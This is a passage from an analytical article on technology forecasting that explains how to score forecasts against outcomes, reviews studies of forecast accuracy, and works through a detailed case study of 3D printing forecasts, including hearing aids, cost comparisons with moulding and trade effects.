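A range of 30 to 50 percent is probably a fairer summary than a single number. If the first two corrections both applied, the rate would rise to about 63 percent, so most technologies may eventually recover.

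The base rate also has no time limit, so it counts technologies that recovered after three years as well as those that took twenty. The chance that a technology now in the trough will reach mainstream use within ten years must therefore be lower than the chance that it will ever do so, and the chance that it will transform an industry by then is lower still.

The base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about the particular technology should change the estimate. Suppose 40 of 100 technologies in the trough will recover, and early customers place repeat orders for three-quarters of those 40 and a quarter of the other 60. Then 45 technologies have repeat orders, and 30 of them will recover, a 67 percent chance. Of the 55 without repeat orders, 10 will recover, a chance of about 18 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how one fact about customers can matter far more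 than a technology's position on the curve.

What the boom paid for may also matter. The Economist's two best examples of the full cycle are Britain's railways and the internet. Investors in the 19th century bought railway shares until the market crashed, and the companies then built the lines with the capital they had raised. When the internet bubble burst in 2000, 135 big dotcom companies failed, but telecoms firms had already spent billions on fibre-optic cables that later carried the internet's traffic. A technology may be more likely to complete the cycle if its boom leaves behind something this useful than if most of the money goes on marketing. Two examples can't establish that, and people remember them partly because they succeeded.

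### Using the curve without the recovery

Some users of the hype cycle don't claim it can predict which technologies will succeed. Frank Blaauw, a manager at the telecoms company Liberty Global, told Virgin Media Business that it helps with timing, such as when confirming whether to start work on a mainstream product. He also called it subjective, said it had no data behind it, and recommended using other sources as well, "including common sense".

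There is a reasonable argument for this kind of use. Shi and Herniman point out that models based on adoption have little or no predictive power before anyone has adopted the technology, while expectations exist from the beginning. Expectations also have consequences. Shi and Herniman describe research by Konrad and colleagues on fuel cells, where shared expectations gave many different organisations a common point of reference and helped coordinate their work. When expectations collapse, a supplier may lose its funding even though its product is improving. A hospital about to sign a seven-year contract therefore has good reason to ask whether the supplier could survive a slump, and it can ask this without knowing whether the technology will eventually recover.

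Buyers can also use the curve as a reminder not to judge a product by its publicity, good or bad. That advice is just as sound if only four in ten technologies leave the trough.

Even as a guide to attention, the curve doesn't fit every technology. If the estimates are right, about half never have a trough. The Economist's examples of steady growth include cloud computing, solar power and social media. A buyer who waited for a slump before investing in any of these would have delayed for a very long time.

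## How to score a technology forecast

Researchers who have scored long-range technology forecasts report success rates from 14 percent to 89 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as a success, so a hit rate means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule. Even for a single forecast, a vendor and a disappointed customer can reach opposite verdicts from the same sales figures unless someone settled beforehand what the forecast meant.

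### The procedure

Suppose an analyst writes that households own 5 million air-quality monitors, that they will own 80 million in five years, and that the monitors will transform the treatment of asthma. Scoring this invented forecast takes six steps:

1. Find the original statement and its date. News stories often leave out the year or a caveat. Keep a copy and don't edit it. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, leaves a set of dated predictions from 2018 as they were and puts later updates in a separate column.
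2. Fix the quantity, population, deadline and definition before looking up what happened. "Own" might mean monitors in use or all those sold since launch, and "households" might mean one country or the world. Somebody also has to decide whether a thermostat with an air sensor is a monitor.
3. Find an actual figure that counts the same things. If there isn't one, mark the forecast as unscorable.
4. Compute the errors in size, timing and growth.
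5. Compare the forecast with a simple extrapolation that uses only figures available on the day of the forecast.
6. Record separately whether the promised transformation occurred. Households could own 80 million monitors without any doctor treating asthma differently.

Finding an actual figure that matches what was forecast is often the hardest part. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, established what had happened for only 435 of 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. One forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that the analysts found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

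The last step matters because transformation seems harder to predict than technology, and a single score for both would hide the difference. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

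### The error measures

Suppose households own 20 million monitors in year 5 and don't own 80 million until year 11. Before the forecast, ownership had been growing by 25 percent a year.

The size error is the actual value divided by the forecast value, here 20 / 80 = 0.25. A result below 1 means the forecast was too high. The timing error is the year ownership reached the forecast level minus the year the analyst gave, here 11 − 5 = 6 years. Nobody can calculate it until year 11, so someone scoring the forecast in year 8 can only record "at least three years".

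The annual growth rate over n years is (end / start)^(1/n) − 1. The analyst's figures imply (80 / 5)^(1/5) − 1, or 74 percent a year. Actual growth was (20 / 5)^(1/5) − 1, or 32 percent.

The log error is log₂(actual / forecast), which is −2 here because the market was two doublings short of the forecast. It is useful for averaging errors across several forecasts. If one forecast is four times too high and another is four times too low, their size errors are 0.25 and 4, which average about 2.1 and make the forecaster look too cautious. The log errors are −2 and 2, which average zero and correctly show no bias. Averaging the log errors without their minus signs gives their typical size.

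| | Analyst's forecast | Continuing 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership in year 5 (actual: 20 million) | 80 million | 15.3 million |
| Size error | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| Log error | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Annual growth to year 5 (actual: 32%) | 74% | 25% |
| Date for 80 million (actual: year 11) | Year 5 | Year 12.4 |
| Timing error | 6 years late | 1.4 years early |

The extrapolation was a much better forecast than the analyst's, even though only the analyst predicted that growth would speed up. The analyst expected growth to triple, and it rose by about a quarter.

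Size and timing errors can also give very different impressions of the same forecast. A forecast that is 2 percent too high will come true about a month late if the quantity is growing by 25 percent a year, but about 20 years late if it is growing by 0.1 percent a year. A manufacturer planning capacity needs to know the size error, while a hospital deciding when to train its staff probably cares more about timing.

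Extrapolation does better in this example, and real forecasters also struggle to beat simple rules. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, asked American adults to rate 65 consumer products on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. They predicted each product's ownership rate with a model fitted to the other products. The average error was 12.0 percentage points, against 14.4 for a baseline that used only the number of years since launch. Ratings from AI models reduced the error further, but those models' training data may have shown which products succeeded. But their predictions of how ownership would change between 2022 and 2025 were no better than assuming no change.

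More information doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests predictions of which technological capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model that used four facts about past advances ranked the capabilities better than one that also used 20 indicators about products on the market.

Extrapolation is a reasonable baseline for a few years of early growth, but a scorer should use a baseline that levels off if the forecast runs much longer. Another 15 years of 25 percent growth after year 5 would take the extrapolated total to 434 million monitors, more than one for every person in the United States.

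### How scores go wrong

The most common way to rescue a failed forecast is probably to widen the definition. Suppose that by year 5 manufacturers have put air sensors in 50 million thermostats and phones. Counting them raises the total from 20 million to 70 million and the size error from 0.25 to 0.88, although nobody has bought an extra monitor. Scorers may also widen a definition in good faith. Mullins's analysts had to include buses and trucks when they checked a forecast about energy use by automobiles. A scorer who can't avoid such a change should report the result under both definitions.

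Quietly revising a forecast has a similar effect. If the analyst cuts the forecast to 22 million in year 4, the new size error is 0.91, which looks excellent. But that is the score for a one-year forecast, and a buyer who invested in year 0 was relying on the 80 million. Revising a forecast is sensible as long as the forecaster keeps the old one and scores both. For example, Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, notes that in each new national technology survey in Japan, experts postponed the date by which they expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading. Anyone who read only the latest survey would have missed these delays.

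A forecast can also give a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong. If the analyst had predicted between 10 million and 100 million monitors, the forecast would have been correct but of little use to a factory. A scorer should therefore record both whether the outcome fell inside the range and how wide the range was (here the top is ten times the bottom).

Forecasts in dollars need particular care because they may refer to either market value or economic value. If households buy 5 million monitors in a year at $100 each, the market is worth $500 million. An estimate that monitors create $3 billion of economic value might include avoided hospital visits and fewer days off work, and manufacturers receive almost none of that money. Sales figures therefore can't confirm such an estimate, and a sales forecast that proved too high is still wrong even if the estimated economic value is large.

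Vague forecasts are the easiest to mark as hits. In 1964 a group of experts predicted "wide access" to a central data storage facility between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same experts predicted "reliable" weather forecasts without saying how accurate those forecasts had to be. It is fairest to score a prediction as "unscorable" if reasonable readings of it give different verdicts.

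Forecasters who score their own predictions can interpret them generously. The futurist blog Andy Hinesight puts the accuracy of its author and colleagues at about 67 percent, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent. Independent panels have usually given lower scores, although they judged different forecasts.

Many forecasts are never scored, and forecasters have less reason to be careful when they don't expect anyone to check. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes two researchers who published a list of ten research areas they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score it once they had data through 2021. A search found no sign that they did.

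### What the large studies found

Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 had come true or were on the way to doing so. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, breaks the results down into 18 fields. The hit rate was 18 percent for housing and 78 percent for new materials, and the median across the fields was 45 percent.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar result for 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight judges rated each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and about 45 percent averaged high enough to count as accurate. The judges gave high marks to the business use of computers and low marks to human hibernation. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year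 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true.

A stricter test counts a forecast as successful only if the event happens close to the predicted date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used this test, as did Mullins, a member of the same team, in later work. Both allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. In a larger 2012 study, Mullins checked 1,055 forecasts and found that six of eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

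The highest success rates come from studies with looser tests. Yokoo reports on Japan's first five national surveys, in which experts answered the same questionnaire twice and saw a summary of everyone's answers in between. Later panels judged that about 70 percent of the developments in the surveys had happened at least partly, but didn't compare the actual dates with the predicted ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten US Army scientists to assess 81 forecasts for 2020, some of which came from a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Of the forecasts, 81 percent scored at least 0.5, and 89 percent were at least about a promising area of research.

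The last column of the table shows how the invented forecast of 80 million monitors would probably fare under each study's rule.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counts as a success | Result | The monitor forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | US predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% | Hit |
| Albright | 100 | Judges agree that it has materialised | About 45% | Depends on the judges |
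| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | Miss |
| Mullins (2018) | 435 | Same rule, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% | Miss |
| Yokoo | Topics from five surveys | At least partly realised | About 70% | Hit |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Fully tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere, with partial credit | 76% | Hit |

A forecast that was four times too high would count as a success in half of these studies. Kott and Perconti defend their rule by arguing that technical readiness is easier to judge objectively than adoption, which also depends on competition and the market. That makes sense for an army deciding which research to fund, but someone judging whether a product will sell mostly needs to know about the market. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and, as they acknowledge, didn't count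 important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

### Horizon, method and field

The evidence is mixed on whether longer forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply after ten years, whereas Mullins found hit rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. The 30 percent rule makes long forecasts easier to get right, because a 30-year forecast gets an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast gets only six years. But both studies used that rule, so it can't explain the difference. The mix of subjects might explain it, because Fye and colleagues looked only at technology, while almost a third of Mullins's forecasts were about population, which tends to change slowly.

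Studies agree more that quantitative methods work better than expert opinion, at least for predicting dates. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's 2018 study, forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time and forecasts from experts 16 percent. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16 percent mainly reflects that report's accuracy.

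Mullins also concludes, unconvincingly, that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Expert forecasts did worse than that, and the statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction about timing.

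Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Mullins's result may understate forecasters' overoptimism, because timing errors could be calculated only for events that had happened, which leaves out predictions that still hadn't come true decades later. Forecasts can also be far too cautious. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that manufacturers in the 1990s adopted the internet much faster than forecasters had expected.

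Forecasts about computing scored well in several of the studies. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts as correct, but fewer than about half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. These high scores are mostly for predicting that something would exist or work, so they don't show that forecasters can predict how many people will buy it.

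TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, comes closest to testing adoption forecasts directly. Its experts predict when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries, which is where Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau. According to Kott and Perconti, TechCast reports average errors of +3 to −1 years for forecasts ten years ahead, but it apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30 percent.

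It is reasonable to start by assuming that a ten-year adoption forecast from a vendor or analyst has about a one in three chance of coming true within three years of the stated date. This figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins, which looked mostly at forecasts that were not about adoption. A forecast that continues an established trend should get higher odds than one that needs growth to triple.

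## 3D printing: what was forecast and what happened

Forecasters in the early 2010s got 3D printing wrong in both directions. Wohlers Associates, a consulting firm that publishes a widely cited annual report on the industry, made a revenue forecast in 2013 that turned out too low and one in 2014 that was far too high. The bigger claims, that every home would have a printer and that factories would print most goods instead of moulding them, have not come true. But printing did take over a few kinds of manufacturing, most completely that of hearing aids.

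### The claims

Engineers had used 3D printers for about 30 years, mostly to make prototypes, before the public took much interest. Prices then fell because early patents had expired on material extrusion, which builds an object from layers of melted plastic, and small companies were selling home machines for less than $500 (Gartner, 2014).

In April 2012 The Economist announced a "third industrial revolution" on its cover, with 3D printing as one of the main technologies. Kurke's *Attacking the 3D Printing Hype Cycle* repeats a prediction then circulating that within ten years people would print their houses and own at least one 3D printer.

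Growth in sales of cheap printers was already slowing. Wohlers Associates' *Wohlers Report 2013* (2013) estimates that the market for "personal" printers, defined as those under $5,000, grew by an average of 346 percent a year from 2008 to 2011 but by only 46 percent in 2012. Most of the buyers were hobbyists, engineering students, schools and colleges, so these sales were weak evidence of demand from ordinary households.

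Wohlers Associates expected 3D printing to matter more in factories than in homes. Trade and Industry Development's *3D Printing & Additive Manufacturing Industry to Quadruple Size in 4 Years* (2014) quotes Tim Caffrey, senior consultant at Wohlers, as saying, "The money is in manufacturing, not prototyping."

### Gartner's placements

3D printing first appeared at the left end of Gartner's chart in about 2007, according to Fabbaloo's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Positions 3D Printing* (2014). By 2012 it was at the top of the peak. Olesker's *Gartner's 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012) reports that Gartner expected breakthrough advances "in the near future", which is too vague to score.

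In 2013 Gartner put enterprise printing on the slope of enlightenment, while consumer printing was still near the peak in 2014. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes enterprise printing's move as quite a journey, since it had apparently skipped the trough. But according to Shapeways' *3D Printing Hits the Peak of the Gartner Hype Cycle*, the 2012 report had defined the technology as printing at home. If so, the apparent jump came from Gartner plotting enterprise printing separately in 2013. The two meanings of "3D printing" may also explain why Mullany and The Economist disagreed about it.

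Gartner (2014) justified the split by saying that the two markets have different uses and requirements. By then it was publishing a whole hype cycle for 3D printing, with these estimates of the time to mainstream adoption:

| Use | Gartner's estimate in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Prototyping | Already in general use |
| Enterprise printing | 2 to 5 years |
| Consumer printing | 5 to 10 years |
| Classrooms, and very large structures | More than 10 years |

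Kurke objected to an earlier placement of all 3D printing five to ten years from the plateau, because a wide range of businesses were already using it productively. The split answered most of this objection. It also correctly put businesses ahead of households, which found uses for the technology well after businesses did.

Gartner (2015) said that printed hearing aids and dental devices were already in mainstream use, and placed printed medical devices in general at the peak of the hype cycle. It predicted that printed hip and knee replacements would be in mainstream use within two to five years, and that bioprinting, the printing of living tissue, was at least five to ten years away. Scoring the hip and knee forecast would require knowing what share of replacements were printed by 2020, and Gartner didn't say what share would count as mainstream use.

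### Scoring the numbers

In 2013, Wohlers Associates forecast that revenue from 3D printers, materials, software and printing services would reach $10.8 billion in 2021. In 2014, it forecast more than $21 billion for 2020, over twice what its earlier forecast had implied for that year. Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup Of 3D Printing Market Forecasts And Estimates, 2014* (2014) lists equity analysts' forecasts for 2020 ranging from $7 billion to $21.3 billion. Frost & Sullivan's *Future of 3-D Printing* (2014) forecast $21.5 billion by 2025.

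In October 2014, Gartner forecast that 217,350 3D printers would ship in 2015 and more than 2.3 million in 2018, when buyers would spend $13.4 billion on them. Gartner (2015) forecast shipments of more than 5.6 million for 2019, and Gartner (2016) more than 6.7 million for 2020. The 2016 forecast was in effect a cut, because another year of doubling would have taken shipments from 5.6 million in 2019 to more than 11 million in 2020.

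Additive manufacturing revenue was nearly $12.8 billion in 2020 (Wohlers Associates, *New Wohlers Report 2021 Finds 7.5% Growth in Additive*, 2021) and more than $15.2 billion in 2021 (Geiselman, *Additive manufacturing shifts toward production*). The latest total, for 2025, is $24.2 billion, of which 26 percent, or about $6.3 billion, came from selling and servicing printers (Wohlers Associates, *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B*, 2026).

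Worldwide shipments are harder to establish. The closest available figure is for Chinese exports, which *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale* puts at 5.03 million printers in 2025, based on Chinese customs data.

| Forecast | Outcome | Size error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlers Associates, 2013: $10.8 billion revenue in 2021 | $15.2 billion | 1.41 | At least 2 years early |
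| Wohlers Associates, 2014: $21 billion revenue in 2020 | $12.8 billion | 0.61 | 4 years late |
| Frost & Sullivan, 2014: $21.5 billion revenue in 2025 | $24.2 billion | 1.13 | 1 year early |
| Gartner, 2014: 217,350 printers in 2015 | 219,168 | 1.01 | On time |
| Gartner, 2014: $13.4 billion spent on printers in 2018 | About $6.3 billion in 2025 | Probably below 0.5 | At least 7 years late |
| Gartner, 2016: 6.7 million printers in 2020 | Chinese exports of 5.03 million in 2025 | No matching count | Probably 5 or 6 years late |

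The four-year delay in the second row is based on a 2024 total of $21.9 billion, reported by Defense and Munitions. That publication assigns the total to 2025, but Wohlers Associates dates the 9.1 percent growth that produced it to 2024.

Extrapolating past growth would have been more accurate than either of Wohlers Associates' long-range forecasts. The industry had grown by an average of 25.4 percent a year over 25 years, according to the 2013 report. At that rate, it would have grown from its 2012 size to $16.9 billion in 2021, a size error of 0.90, and from $3.07 billion in 2013 to $15.0 billion in 2020, a size error of 0.86. Wohlers Associates assumed in its first forecast that growth would slow to about 19 percent a year, and in its second that it would speed up to about 32 percent. Actual growth was 23 or 24 percent a year over both periods.

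The pandemic explains only part of the second miss. Growth fell to 7.5 percent in 2020 after averaging 27.4 percent over the previous ten years. If growth had matched that average, revenue would have been about $15.2 billion, still almost $6 billion short of the forecast.

Gartner was extrapolating too, but from a much shorter trend. Its first shipment forecast, reported in *3D Printer Market to Grow Rapidly Through 2015* (Eddy, 2013), was for 56,507 printers in 2013. Its estimates then roughly doubled each year, to 108,151 in 2014 and 219,168 in 2015. Its one-year forecast for 2015 was almost exactly right. It was much riskier to assume that shipments would keep doubling for another three or four years, especially as Gartner itself said that growth had "languished" for most of the previous 30 years.

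Shipments did eventually come close to the forecast. *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months* (2026) reports growth of 44.7 percent over the same months of 2025. If that growth continues, Chinese exports alone will pass 6.7 million this year. Revenue fell short because the printers are so cheap. Gartner's 2014 figures imply an average price of about $5,800 in 2018, whereas the average export value of a Chinese printer in 2025 was about $320. A supplier who used the unit forecast to plan revenue would have greatly overestimated it, even once shipments reached the forecast.

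These scores also depend on whose revenue estimate is used. *3D Printing Industry Worth $10.6B, Says Annual SmarTech Analysis Data* (2022) gives the research firm SmarTech's estimate for 2021 as $10.6 billion, about 30 percent below Wohlers Associates' figure. Against that estimate, the $10.8 billion forecast would be almost exact. It's fairer to judge Wohlers Associates by its own estimates, but no estimates match Frost & Sullivan's forecast equally well, so its size error is less certain. The Wohlers series may also have changed slightly. *Wohlers Report 2025 shows 9.1% AM industry growth* (2025) says that the standards body ASTM International took over the report's production that year.

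McKinsey's *Additive manufacturing* estimates that the economic impact of 3D printing could reach $100 billion to $250 billion by 2025 if adoption continued at its current rate, a lower figure than McKinsey had published in 2013. It also cites analysts who expected a direct market of at least $20 billion by 2020. Industry revenue was $24.2 billion in 2025, so the impact estimate would require $4 to $10 of impact per dollar of revenue. That ratio seems high for a prototype but plausible for an aircraft part that saves fuel for 20 years. Without a measured total for economic impact, revenue can't show whether the forecast was right.

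### Why most factories still use moulds

3D printing has almost no set-up cost, so the thousandth part costs about as much as the first. Injection moulding forces melted plastic into a metal mould that is expensive to make, but each part is then very cheap.

Suppose that a mould costs $20,000 and each moulded part costs another $1, while a printed part costs $11. (The figures are invented.) The two methods cost the same when the saving per part has paid for the mould:

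break-even volume = mould cost / (printed unit cost − moulded unit cost) = 20,000 / (11 − 1) = 2,000 parts

| Parts made | Cost per printed part | Cost per moulded part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $11 | $201 |
| 1,000 | $11 | $21 |
| 2,000 | $11 | $11 |
| 10,000 | $11 | $3 |
| 100,000 | $11 | $1.20 |

Halving the cost of a printed part to $5.50 would raise the break-even point to about 4,400 parts, and cutting it to $2 would raise the break-even point to 20,000. Even then, a company that sells millions of identical bottle caps would still buy a mould. The Dutch bank ING (2021) says that printing cannot compete on cost for uniform mass products such as bottles, plugs and rubbish bags, and that industry experts don't expect this to change soon.

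Whether printing is cheaper than moulding depends on how many parts one mould can make before the design changes. A company that sells 10,000 brackets but redesigns them after every 1,000 needs ten moulds, so printing is cheaper for all 10,000. If every customer needs a different shape, as with a hearing aid, each mould would make only one part.

Several other costs make printing less attractive than the simple comparison suggests:

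- **Speed.** If a printer takes two hours per part, it would need almost 23 years of continuous work to make 100,000. A moulding machine that produces one part every 30 seconds would take about five weeks. A factory can buy more printers, but then it has to pay for and look after them.
- **Finishing.** Workers may have to remove supports, smooth surfaces or machine a printed part to its exact size. If this adds $4 per part, the break-even volume drops from 2,000 to about 1,400.
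- **Materials.** Gartner counts seven different printing technologies, each with its own materials, build sizes, and strengths and weaknesses. A printer that makes a good plastic prototype may be unable to make the same part in the metal that the finished product needs.
- **Certification.** Aircraft and medical manufacturers have to show that printed parts are consistently safe. If that costs $30,000 and the moulded part already has approval, printing has the higher fixed cost as well as the higher unit cost, and it is never cheaper at any volume.

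The calculation also leaves out what printing can do that moulding can't. A printed part may be lighter or replace a dozen parts that would otherwise need assembly, which can make it worth buying even if it costs more to make.

### Where printing took over

Hearing aids are the clearest success. In *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019) report that manufacturers now print nearly all of them. Each custom shell has to fit one person's ear, and printing cut the work from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing. The US International Trade Commission's *3D Printing and Hearing Aids* says that the American manufacturer Starkey prints 98 percent of its hearing aids.

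Companies had been trying to 3D print hearing aids since the late 1980s, though people often cite the industry's switch, which took under 500 days, as evidence of how fast the technology can spread. Companies first needed a scanner, which two Danish graduate students prototyped in 2001, and a printable material that was safe to wear, which a German firm launched in 2002. A suitable printer followed in 2005. Someone who forecast in 1990 that 3D printing would transform the hearing-aid industry would have waited more than 15 years to be proved right.

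Dentistry has the same need for individual shapes. Makers of clear aligners, which straighten teeth in small steps, print a mould for each step of each patient's treatment and shape the plastic aligner over it. The aligner itself usually isn't printed. Freund and colleagues describe a British company, Renishaw, whose machines run for eight to ten hours to make crowns and bridges from metal powder. Orthopaedic companies print titanium implants with a porous surface that bone can grow into.

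Aerospace companies usually turn to 3D printing for complicated shapes in small numbers. Gartner reported in 2016 that aircraft manufacturers had been printing low-volume parts with complex designs for years, and rocket companies print engine parts with internal cooling channels that are difficult to machine. *The Squeezed Middle* (Schwaar, 2026) reports strong demand from drone makers and from Chinese suppliers of titanium phone parts, such as the hinges of folding phones. The phone parts are a partial exception to the low-volume rule and suggest that printing can win some large orders when the material is expensive to cut and the shape is awkward.

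Prototyping is the oldest mainstream use of 3D printing. A designer who needs one copy of a part today and a slightly different one tomorrow is always far below the break-even volume. Designers already used the technology this way before the hype, so its success in prototyping doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

### Did printing shrink world trade?

If customers could print goods where they needed them, companies would ship fewer goods across borders. ING (2017) calculated that if investment in printers kept growing at its then-current rate, printers would make half of all manufactured goods by 2060, eliminating almost a quarter of world trade. If investment doubled every five years, printers would reach that share by 2040 and eliminate two-fifths of trade. VoxEU cites a more moderate estimate by Lund and Bughin that printing and automation together could lower trade by 10 percent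 by 2030.

Freund and colleagues tested the basic idea on hearing aids. Almost the whole industry switched to 3D printing around 2007, so they could compare trade before and after the switch. Using data on exports from 117 countries between 1995 and 2016, they compared changes in exports of hearing aids and of similar high-tech instruments. They adjusted for lasting differences between products and for events, such as recessions, that affected all of a country's exports.

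Hearing-aid trade rose by 58 percent relative to the other products, when it should have fallen if printing had moved production closer to customers. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 115 percent. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 73 to 79 percent.

They also used a second method, synthetic control. For each of 33 countries that exported hearing aids throughout the period, they built a weighted mix of other high-tech products whose exports had followed a similar path before the switch. By 2016, hearing-aid exports were 56 percent above that mix. A difference at least this large turned up in 12 percent of the random comparisons where no switch had taken place (p = 0.12), so the result is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The corresponding estimate for imports, a 77 percent increase, was significant.

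3D printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, so people bought more of them. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by around 25 percent after 2007. Hearing aids are also light, so they cost little to ship. Making them takes scanners, software and skilled technicians as well as a printer. Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore remained the main exporters.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on a single product. If something else raised demand for hearing aids after 2007, the method would attribute that increase to printing as well. Freund and colleagues therefore looked at 35 other products that companies had begun to print, and again found faster growth in trade, though the effect was much smaller. It was also weaker for heavier products, and they think it could reverse for bulky ones. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects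 on Global Trade* reports that the version later published in a journal found that exports of hearing aids doubled or nearly doubled within five years. It also warns that production could still become more local if printers get easier for small producers and consumers to use.

The study is good evidence against the claim that printing automatically shortens supply chains, but it can't rule out a fall in trade decades from now if companies learn to print cars and furniture cheaply. ING cited the study in 2021 when it revised its forecast. It then expected printing to account for about 5 percent of manufacturing by around 2040, a tenth of the share in its earlier, faster scenario, and to reduce trade by about 4.5 percent.

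### The crash and the second boom

Investors responded to the hype more than customers did. Shares in 3D Systems and Stratasys, the two leading listed printer makers, rose sharply in 2013, then lost most of their value over the next two years. Stratasys bought MakerBot, the best-known maker of home printers, in 2013, near the top of the market, and merged it with a rival in 2022. A second wave of printing companies listed around 2020 and 2021 by merging with SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private firm. *Where is 3D Printing in Gartner's Hype Cycle?* describes these deals as having "turned sour" and puts the industry in the trough. Desktop Metal, one of the most prominent companies in this wave, filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

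The home printer market recovered, with different companies leading it. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) reports that shipments of printers under $2,500 rose 26 percent in 2025, while those of industrial machines over $100,000 fell for the fourth year in a row. Chinese companies shipped more than 90 percent of the printers under $2,500. Bambu Lab had 37 percent of that market, and Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab overtakes Creality as the world's top-selling budget 3D printer brand* reports that it took first place from Creality that year. By the first quarter of 2026, according to Schwaar, printers at or below $2,500 brought in 54 percent of all printer revenue. Industrial shipments had also begun to recover, rising 18 percent from a year earlier.

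The new machines are faster, more reliable and work out of the box. Gartner had predicted in 2014 that "plug and print" machines would drive the consumer market, starting in 2015. It was right that printers were too hard to use, but it badly underestimated how long manufacturers would take to fix this.

However, cheap printers aren't always bought for home use. Gartner said in 2016 that the main buyers of "consumer" printers were schools and the engineering, marketing and creative departments of companies. CONTEXT says today's buyers include professionals and print farms, which are workshops that run many cheap printers side by side.

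### Homes, factories and niches

The forecast of a printer in every home failed by a wide margin. In 2025, China exported about 1.95 million printers to the United States, which has more than 130 million households. Even if each printer had gone to a different home, they would have reached only about 1.5 percent of households. Five years of exports at that rate would reach at most 7.5 percent, and exports were lower in earlier years. Gartner's more cautious forecast, that consumer printing would be mainstream between 2019 and 2024, also failed if mainstream means anywhere near 30 percent of households. Home printing is now a large and fast-growing hobby, which is more than most people expected after MakerBot's decline.

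Many factories use 3D printers, but printing has not transformed manufacturing as a whole. Adoption figures can overstate its role. Gartner predicted in 2016 that 75 percent of enterprises would use 3D printing to support manufacturing by 2020, and a factory with a single printer making tools for its assembly line could count towards that. ING estimated that printing accounted for 0.1 percent of global manufacturing in 2021 and forecast that this share would reach 5 percent by around 2040. The share would have to grow by about 23 percent a year to get there, but the 3D printing industry's revenue has grown by only about 12 percent a year since 2021. At that rate, the share would still be below 1 percent in 2040, even if the rest of manufacturing didn't grow.

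The strongest claims for 3D printing came true for hearing aids, where it replaced the old production method. It is also now routine in parts of dentistry and aerospace. All3DP's *Gartner's 3D Printing Hype Curve* describes dental services as approaching the plateau while consumer printing was in the middle of the trough. It suggests that people barely noticed the successful uses because they were industrial and seemed boring. A dentist deciding whether to invest in 2014 would have learned more from how many different shapes patients needed than from any forecast for 3D printing as a whole.

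## The Internet of Things: what was forecast and what happened

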